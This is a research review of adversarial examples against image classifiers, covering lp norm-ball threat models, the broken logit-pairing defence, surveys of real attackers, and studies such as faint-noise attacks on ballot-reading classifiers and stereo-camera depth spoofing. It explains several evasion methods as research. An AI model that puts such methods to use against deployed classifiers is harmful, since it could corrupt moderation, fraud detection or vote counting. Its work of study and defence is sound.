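Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction r of ordinary images, an attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake and can then submit the same image repeatedly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, this takes 50 tries. An attacker with 10,000 submissions could therefore cause errors on about 99.5% of them.

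By the same formula, an attacker would need about 8 tries against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, which has lower clean accuracy, and about 21 against the ordinarily trained version. A single try would have a 12.7% chance of success against the first network and a 4.8% chance against the second. But if the attacker has thousands of tries and can repeat a mistake, both networks fail almost completely, so the difference in clean accuracy hardly matters.

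Goodfellow therefore argues that lowering ordinary error is not a sufficient defence. To keep the total error rate over 10,000 submissions to 5%, a classifier could misclassify only about one ordinary image in 10,000, and many tasks are probably too ambiguous for that. Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing while in use. The simplest would store every input and decline to classify repeats. This would stop exact repetition, but an attacker could add a little noise to each copy, and honest users also send duplicates, such as the same email to two people.

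The test set attack works only if the attacker can try many inputs and does not much care which one succeeds. Someone spreading fake political images can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and use whichever one the detector passes. An intruder at a guarded door usually cannot do the same, because each failure risks arrest and the intruder must use their own face. Goodfellow thinks that accuracy on altered inputs is a useful measure for cases like the guarded door, unless the intruder can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. The attack also takes longer if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, roughly ten times as long when there are ten classes.

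Attackers do not need expertise to find ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

A very low ordinary error rate may not stop an attacker who searches harder, either. In earlier work on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, Gilmer and other colleagues had shown that an adversary could reliably find errors even when the classifier misclassified fewer than one random input in 100 million. The networks were close to the best l2 robustness possible at their error rates, so large gains in robustness would have required fewer ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that such a tight limit applied to photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error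 in Noise* (2019) later gave theoretical and experimental evidence of a related link in image classifiers between errors on slightly perturbed images and errors on images with random noise.

### A leading defence outside its norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence against attackers who ignore the norm limit. They chose the MNIST network from Mądry's group, which nobody had broken at its l∞ budget of 0.3 despite many attempts. They modelled the attacker on someone who posts intimate pictures to harass another person and wants to get past an automatic filter. This attacker must keep the victim recognisable but does not care if the alterations are obvious. The equivalent rule for MNIST is that the picture must still clearly show the original digit.

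Their first attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7, counting steps horizontally and vertically. It reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the picture in a random direction. It used no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data, and found an error after a median of 6 queries.

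Neither attack stays within the 0.3 budget, so neither refutes the original claim, and Gilmer and colleagues call the background result unsurprising. More importantly, a larger budget would not fix the problem, because the altered digits are so far from the originals that a norm ball large enough to contain them would also contain other digits.

The demonstration covers one network and one very simple dataset, and its rule for finding the background relies on MNIST's bright digits and plain backdrop. For photographs, the paper suggests that an attacker could mark out the background by hand. An attacker with one picture to post could do this easily, but a researcher who leaves the norm ball in this way can no longer test a defence quickly on thousands of images.

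### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even point

Goodfellow, who wrote the paper with four others, disagreed with them about ordinary errors in a separate passage. The main text suggests that a classifier with mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces a single predictable point for each image. These points have no volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify them.

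On this view, the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. Goodfellow thinks it is usually unrealistic to design only for ordinary inputs, which assumes that attackers never appear, or only for attacked inputs, which assumes that they always do.

An illustrative calculation shows how to choose between these extremes. Suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, and a defended one has 87% and 60%. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The overall accuracies are then

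undefended: 95(1 − q)

defended: 87(1 − q) + 60q.

They are equal when 8(1 − q) = 60q, which gives q = 8/68, or about 11.8%. If attacks are rarer than this, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall, and if they are more common, the defended one does. In general,

break-even share = loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy).

The formula weights all mistakes equally. It also assumes that attackers use the kind of attack used to measure robust accuracy. If they run a test set attack instead, the 60% figure does not apply.

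The dissent illustrates the method with a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to adversarial training a penalty for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. On ImageNet, against targeted attacks with an l∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images and 0.7% for ordinary training.

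Kannan and colleagues called norm-limited attacks a "simplified task" that suits benchmarks better, said that realistic attackers would probably do something else, and warned that their defence was not enough to secure a real system. This is direct evidence that researchers in early 2018 were choosing the norm ball for its tractability, although it does not show why researchers chose it in 2014.

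Gilmer and colleagues reprint a plot from this work in which a model trained with adversarial logit pairing has the same overall accuracy as an undefended model when attacks make up 7.1% of inputs. The plot also includes a model trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. It has higher clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one, but at every share of attacks one of those two has higher overall accuracy.

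The 7.1% figure depends on the reported robust accuracy, which did not hold up. In the same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that the defence's developers had released. The original tests used at most 10 attack steps. With up to 1,000 steps, Engstrom's group reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network output their chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The defence sometimes made the loss around an image more uneven, which slowed the attack without removing the errors. The developers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

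Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of the defence in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. One was another released network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% by using more steps, larger steps and 100 random starting points. Logit pairing did bring some small gains in their tests. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, a network trained with logit pairing scored 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained with adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. By the formula above, this is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 95% of inputs.

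By the same formula, the re-evaluation raises the break-even share from 7.1% to at least 78%, if the plot used the published accuracies. Those accuracies give a gain of 27.2 points in robust accuracy, which implies a loss of about 2.1 points on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.6%, so the gain is at most 0.6 points. Goodfellow's method is still sound, but it needs a trustworthy robust accuracy figure. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so if the undefended model already scores close to zero, a stronger attack can raise the break-even share but not lower it.

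The calculation also reveals a weakness in the main text, which concludes that "Degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure." This is right if attackers rarely use small perturbations, because the defence then lowers accuracy without preventing enough errors to compensate. If attackers use them often enough, a defence can prevent more errors than it causes, even though it lowers clean accuracy. The objection to lost accuracy therefore depends on the claim that attackers have better options than small perturbations.

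### Replies and the premises that stand alone

The strongest counterexample is *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, November 2018), which studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance rather than by the web page's code. The paper calls this a "perfect example" of a case that fits the standard threat model. The ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, so publishers and advertising networks can download and study it. They have money at stake and must get particular advertisements through, so they can't just try different ones until one works. They also don't want readers to notice any alteration. Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual detectors with a 100% success rate. In one attack, a Facebook user posted an altered image that made the ad-blocker hide another user's post.

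Ad-blocking is a good reason to doubt the claim that no real system fits the standard rules. The publisher has a motive, full knowledge of the model, direct control of pixels and a fixed starting point. It is less certain that the publisher's changes must be invisible, since readers might accept a faint texture or a coloured border around an advertisement, and either could fall outside an lp budget. Facebook was in any case already evading one ad-blocker by scrambling the page code around its "Sponsored" label, a change readers cannot see.

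Medical fraud is another candidate. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) had argued in April that health-care payments give people a financial reason to manipulate diagnostic software, and they successfully attacked classifiers in three clinical fields. That motive does not by itself require small changes to an image. A fraudster who controls which image the software receives might be able to submit another patient's scan. Subtle alteration becomes more attractive if an auditor later compares the image with the patient's other records.

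Gilmer and colleagues had allowed that a realistic case for lp robustness might emerge, and they wanted researchers to study any such case in practical detail rather than treat it as support for norm-ball research in general. The ad-blocker therefore weakens their survey of real systems but leaves most of their argument intact, because a paper about another system, such as stop sign recognition, still needs a plausible attacker of that system.

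The demand for a plausible attacker does not depend on the other premises, but it applies only to work that claims to improve security. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, list two further reasons to study defences, neither of which requires a real attacker. One is to find out how badly a system could fail under rare natural conditions, and the other is to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception.

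They also partly defend the norm ball as a security test. They agree that it is "highly limited" and that robustness inside it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This follows when the attacker can make any small change, such as by altering an image file before uploading it. An attacker who has to print a pattern and hold it up to a camera may not be able to exploit the same failure, because many tiny pixel changes would not survive the printing. Even where the inference holds, it does not show that the robustness gained is worth the accuracy lost.

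The MNIST defence fails outside its norm ball whoever the attackers are, and anyone can repeat the experiment that shows this. The test set attack is a serious threat when attackers can choose among many inputs, but a much smaller one when the attacker is an advertising network that has to deliver one particular advertisement.

Some readers who agreed with the criticism doubted that the alternative was workable. A blog post with the same title as the paper supports its main argument but points out that "content-preserving" is hard to define. Deciding which changes preserve an image's content requires knowing which images people would treat as equivalent, and working that out may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. The post also warns that if any input the system gets wrong counts as an adversarial example, robustness becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary generalisation.

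Two months after the paper appeared, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without a norm limit. Defenders would build a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles and never make a confident mistake. Attackers would have full access to it and could submit any image that was clearly one or the other. The classifier could decline to answer, but had to be right on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The main prize would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. Without a norm ball, an attack image could not simply take its label from an original image, so people had to judge every one, and an attack succeeded only if their verdict was unanimous. Each team was therefore limited to ten attacks a day.

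## How attackers of deployed systems behave

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues based their argument on imagined scenarios and a search for real examples, which found none. Researchers have since examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, surveyed people who build AI systems, and searched databases of incidents. Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse: that real attackers do not compute gradients, as most white-box attacks require, and that they do not keep their changes small. Only the second claim counts directly against the norm ball, since an attacker can find a tiny change by trial and error, or use gradients to design something as conspicuous as patterned glasses.

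### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The most cited evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" six.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to spot fake login pages. The detector sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022, it sent them 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the screenshots before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest looked unlike anything in the detector's training data.

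In those 100 pages, the attackers most often changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the image (20). Some left out the name (16) or the logo (13), and some pages combined several tactics. None of these tactics requires a gradient, and removing a logo would exceed any usual norm budget. The page only has to look enough like the real one for a visitor to type in a password.

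Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker produced a given page. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample of 100 pages also leaves out attacks that worked perfectly and shows those that partly worked. If an attacker's change worked perfectly, the detector would confidently rate the page as harmless and no analyst would see it.

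In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients had reported. To analyse the messages, they had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a site hides its phishing page from automated scanners. A cloaked page does not need to fool an image classifier, because the classifier never receives it. The sample leaves out messages that also fooled their recipients.

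### Attacking a system rather than a model

Researchers who study norm balls usually consider one classifier that answers every query. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences as having several layers. The first layer checks whether a script is performing the action, and the second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately. The third looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast. Only the last layer classifies the content, and the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly used there.

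A spammer has to pass all four layers of Facebook's defense and usually cannot tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may also respond to the same post in different ways, such as removing it or waiting to see what the account does next. Many black-box attacks send thousands of similar queries in a short time, a pattern the first layer is meant to stop.

The number of queries a black-box attack uses can be a misleading measure of the effort behind it, though researchers often rely on it. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two took all 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others were doing. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day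 12. The team with the most queries had probably automated the work and may have spent the least effort.

The contest also shows that invisibility is different from small distance. Contestants rewrote the pages' code in ways that visitors would not have noticed, and no lp budget on pixels describes that kind of change.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63% used image data, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% tested a real system.

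### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. The others reported data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

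Three of the five described evasion. One said that job applicants were spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Of the three cases, only the recruitment one was fairly clearly deliberate, and it did not involve small changes to images. Elsewhere in the survey, a participant described users who tested different comments against a spam filter and told one another what worked.

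In a second survey, 271 practitioners answered questions between April and July 2023 about what outsiders would be able to do (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, said that outsiders could both obtain their model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. The share who said outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model, was 34.6%.

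The limits on queries also differed from those in research. Among the practitioners, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 black-box attacks in a published overview needed.

These figures describe access to systems rather than attacks on them, and they count every system equally, whether or not anyone has a reason to attack it. The ad-blockers that Tramèr and colleagues studied, for example, would fall in the 4.1% but have motivated attackers. Practitioners can also report only the routes of access they know about. Almost half of them (48.1%) started from a model made by someone else and trained it further. If that original model is public, an attacker can download it and design an attack against it that may also work on the adapted version. The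 share of systems open to something close to a white-box attack could therefore be well above 4.1%.

Both surveys relied on volunteers. The researchers contacted many of them directly or through online communities, and most of the volunteers worked for European or North American organisations. The surveys are therefore better evidence that white-box access is uncommon than of how uncommon it is.

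### Documented incidents

*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care* reports a November 2023 search of four databases of AI incidents and two of cybersecurity incidents. Tuovinen and Halunen looked for confirmed events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. Six incidents met all their criteria.

Three of the six involved getting past a classifier or recognition system:

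- During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook users made small changes to posts containing disinformation so that automatic fact-checking would miss them.
- TikTok users uploaded many different versions of a video of a suicide, and some got past the platform's moderation.
- Fraudsters used a hijacked camera to defeat the facial recognition on a Chinese local government's tax system, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices.

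The first two partly resemble the standard threat model. The attackers started from a particular item and wanted to preserve its meaning, which rules out a test set attack. But they had no reason to make their changes invisible, because viewers did not have the original for comparison and many would not have cared.

Tuovinen and Halunen found 27 more incidents that partly met their criteria, mostly demonstrations by people who meant no harm, and eight others that might have met the criteria. They suggest that harmful attacks on AI are still rare, though victims may hide them, databases may omit them, and keyword searches may miss them. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones but had only 32 incidents. They found that published reports often lack the details needed to establish the attackers' motives. There are too few cases to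 estimate how common any method is, and invisible changes to inputs are probably among the hardest to notice and report.

### Ballots and a budget set by observers

Two 2026 studies of election ballots describe an attacker who has good reason to keep changes hard to see, since a voter who notices them might report them. American voters usually mark a paper ballot by filling in a bubble, and researchers have proposed using image classifiers to decide whether each bubble is filled. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's empty bubbles so that the classifier reads them as filled.

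Kamal and colleagues assumed white-box access, because US voting-equipment standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. To set the budgets, they showed printed examples to six US election security experts and took a majority vote on which changes were imperceptible. The images were 40 × 50 greyscale pictures of single bubbles, so n = 2,000. The panel's main budgets were:

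- l∞: 16/255
- l2: 2
- l1 (the sum of all the absolute changes): 20
- l0: one pixel

This is a rare attempt to base a norm budget on what relevant people can see, but the values are approximate because the researchers tried only six levels for each type of attack. For l1, the next level above 20 was 200, so the experts might begin to notice a change anywhere between the two. Six specialists looking for noise may also be more alert than a voter who has no reason to suspect any.

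The table gives robust accuracy at these budgets before and after the images are printed and scanned. SVM is a linear classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, and CaiT is a transformer, a newer design.

| Classifier | l∞, digital | l∞, printed | l2, digital | l2, printed | l1, digital | l1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
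| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Printing ruined most of the attacks on ResNet-20 but hardly affected those on CaiT. One-pixel attacks failed in print against all four classifiers. The scores near 50% are worse than they look, because half of the test bubbles were blank, and Kamal and colleagues report that classifiers often misread every altered blank bubble while reading every altered filled one correctly. In those cases, an attacker who only needs blank bubbles to count as filled would succeed every time.

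The damage to an election would depend on how close it was. Suppose candidate B leads A by 50% to 49%, with 1% of voters choosing neither. On an altered ballot, a blank vote becomes a vote for A, and a vote for B appears to mark both candidates. If officials discard ballots that appear to mark both, as Kamal and colleagues assume in their worst case, each altered ballot moves the expected margin by 0.51 votes. Altering about 2% of ballots would then cancel B's lead on average. About half of the altered ballots would be discarded, however. Voters wouldn't notice the alterations because people can't see them, but for the same reason, anyone recounting the discarded ballots by hand would see a single mark on each and could correct the count.

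*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, then dropped the white-box assumption and tested eight classifiers at the same budgets. One attack with access to the classifier's probabilities reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 0.4% on digital images. In print, ResNet-20 and three other classifiers read every bubble correctly under all five repeated-query attacks. CaiT was again weaker, and its accuracy fell as low as 66.6%.

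The attacker could still succeed by training a substitute model on printed and scanned bubbles and attacking that. With an l1 budget of 20, this reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 60.4% in print. For six of the eight classifiers, it worked better in print than the corresponding digital attack. The query-based attacks were also given 10,000 or more queries per image, which at most 24% of practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse's team allowed.

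The ballot studies describe a plausible attacker for the lp-norm threat model. They also show that a classifier's low score against digital attacks can greatly overstate the danger from printed ones. They do not document a real attack, because US elections have not yet fully adopted ballot classifiers of this kind.

### A simple pattern that misleads depth cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between two slightly different views. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns could disrupt this matching without any adversarial machine learning. On one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving system.

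The weakness comes from how the cameras sample and align their images, and it affected two conventional matching algorithms and three deep-learning models. Making a road-sign classifier robust to small pixel changes would not help, because the car would still have the wrong distance to the obstacle. Existing defences did not stop the attack, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new one that looks for suspicious matches. Like the ballot studies, this is a demonstration by researchers, so it supports the 2018 claim that attackers have simpler options but does not show that anyone has used this one.

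### Why present behaviour may not last

Attackers have little reason to use a sophisticated method while a simple one works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made this point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. In his view, computing an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. If phishing detectors could handle blurred and missing logos, attackers would need another method and might turn to small perturbations. Such attacks are therefore absent today partly because other defences are weak.

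Later papers more often repeat than test the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese's group for the lack of evidence that they do. It adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that such detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack its target, but notes that a real attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Such an attacker would make much the same kind of change as a researcher without computing gradients.

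A report by Jia for the security company ReliaQuest found that attackers mostly use AI to save time and effort on familiar methods, such as writing convincing phishing pages. This suggests that AI has so far made familiar attacks easier, giving attackers even less reason to switch to other methods. AI could instead encourage them to switch if it took over the engineering work that Berlin described as the main expense.

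## Whether distance in pixels measures what people see

Evidence about real attackers is scarce, but researchers can test one premise of the 2018 argument in a laboratory, that lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice. A norm ball meant to contain the pictures that look the same as the original can be wrong in two ways. It can leave out harmless changes, so that a classifier robust inside the ball still fails on a picture that looks the same. It can also include images whose meaning has changed, in which case the labels copied from the original are wrong and adversarial training teaches the classifier to make mistakes.

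Researchers knew early on that distance in pixels doesn't match what people see. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that people respond to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change in any one pixel, but treats this as "a fairly technical point of little importance in practice".

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Shifting a 32 × 32 colour picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. A person would see almost the same stripes, but all 3,072 values change by 1. The l2 length of the change is √3,072, or about 55.4, the largest possible distance between two images of this size. The l∞ and l0 distances are also at their maximum.

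Rotating or shifting a photograph can also move it far in pixel distance without changing what people recognize in it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. The worst combination for each picture reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. In two of their examples, a dog misclassified as a cat and a horse misclassified as a truck, the l2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, about nine times the maximum possible under an l∞ budget of 8/255. People can easily see a 30-degree rotation, but they still recognize the animal.

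Changes of colour and texture can also be large in pixel terms without looking wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a study in which people chose between original and altered images, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. When the researchers increased ordinary pixel noise to an average l∞ size of about 0.35, its score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. Larger colour changes lowered the score only from 0.476 to 0.437, and larger texture changes from 0.433 to 0.406. Neither drop was statistically significant.

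### Equal distances and unequal appearance

*Mean Squared Error: Love It or Leave It?* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) compares several versions of one photograph, all at nearly the same l2 distance from the original. A version with stretched contrast looks about as good as the original, while others are clearly blurred, noisy or blocky from heavy compression.

Two images at nearly the same distance from an original can need different labels. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change was nearly invisible and had an l2 length of 24.3. The other had an l2 length of 23.2 but removed the ball, which made "strawberry" the better label.

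An l2 budget that allows a faint change to every part of a large photograph can also let an attacker completely repaint a small object in it. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 12.2. Repainting k pixels in any colours gives at most √(3k), which is about 12.1 for a 7 × 7 patch. An l∞ budget of 8/255 allows the faint change but doesn't let an attacker repaint the patch freely, because it limits how much each value can change.

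A limit on the l1 norm, the sum of all changes, doesn't determine how they look either, because the same budget allows both a few bright specks and a faint pattern over much of the picture. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed but also limited the change to any single value to 32/255 or less. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while their typical largest change fell by 80%.

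### Changes of meaning inside the ball

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small lp distance guarantees that people see the same thing. They recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at a similar distance that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network. The labels tested similarity indirectly, because if people who see different versions of a picture label it differently, the versions cannot look alike.

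For the l0 test, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The l2 and l∞ tests used a program and structural similarity (SSIM), a formula from image-quality research that compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. For the l2 test, the program started each attack from an image with high SSIM to the original, or with low SSIM if the aim was to mislead people. For the l∞ test, it raised or lowered the SSIM after each step of projected gradient descent. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

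| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average (l0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same budget can therefore contain images that people read correctly and images that they misread, but the CIFAR-10 budgets were large. The l∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and the l2 budget of 6 is more than three times the l2 norm of changing every value by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no established limit for invisible l2 changes and chose 6 by trial. They accept that smaller budgets might not fool people and do not claim that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible.

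### Models that keep the old answer

An invariance attack changes an image's correct label without changing the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so changes of almost 0.5 rarely affect the rounded picture, and the classifier is very robust under l∞. But an attacker can brighten some faint pixels and darken others until a person sees a 4 instead of a 1, even though both images are identical after rounding.

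The same five researchers then attacked existing defences, reporting fuller results in Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their automatic method does not consult the model under attack:

1. Start with a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training digits with other labels, and find the one that comes closest to the 8.
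3. For an l∞ attack, move each pixel of the 8 towards that target by at most ε. For an l0 attack, copy over only the groups of pixels that make the 8 look like the new digit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They gave a new label to 55% of the digits altered by the l0 attack, which changed about 26 pixels. The l∞ attack changed people's labels for 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, which changed people's labels for 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

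The 2020 paper defines success as at least 70% of people agreeing on a new label, but two of its success rates, 55% for the l0 attack and 21% for the l∞ attack, probably reflect a looser rule. The 2019 paper gives the same rates in a table, while its text reports that 48 and 14 images out of 100 met the 70% threshold. Both papers report that 34 of the l0 images kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus, which leaves 48 of the 100, matching the lower figure. Even by the lower count, about one in seven digits changed its label within the l∞ budget of 0.3 that had become standard for MNIST.

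This qualifies the case for using l∞ distance to copy labels. Goodfellow measured a gap of 0.76 between the two closest MNIST digits with different labels, but that covers only digits in the dataset, and an attacker can draw a new digit that is closer to one with a different label. At a budget of 0.4, the copied labels can contradict each other, because the image halfway between the two closest MNIST digits is 0.38 from each and would receive both labels.

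A certificate does not prevent this failure, because it proves only that the network's answer stays the same. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an l∞ budget of 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically within that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied.

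It is less clear how much robust training adds to the problem. On about 21 images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group never gave the new label, while an undefended network gave it for seven (33%). The sample is small, and a different undefended network in the 2019 paper had also scored 0%. Better evidence comes from a series of networks trained with l∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one.

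Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks can still score well because MNIST images are so uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good one in MNIST, and l∞ noise of 0.4 does not destroy it. A network that relies on clues like this can be accurate on the test set and robust in a large ball, yet miss the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. Rotating and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

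All these measurements come from MNIST, which the researchers chose because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness in large lp balls. For photographs, they cite earlier work in which an l∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. They do not show that a change of 8/255 can alter an image's label.

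### What the replacements give up

It is hard to find a distance that always places two images with the same label closer together than two images with different labels. With such a distance, one example of each class would be enough to classify every image, since the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 for images with the same label and 1 otherwise. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. This standard is very demanding, however, because it requires any two pictures of cats to be closer together than a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. Most proposed replacements for lp aim only to put pictures that look alike close together.

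Wasserstein distance measures the cost of moving brightness around a picture. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, scale both images so that their brightness adds up to 1. If Πᵢⱼ is the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit that far, the distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ

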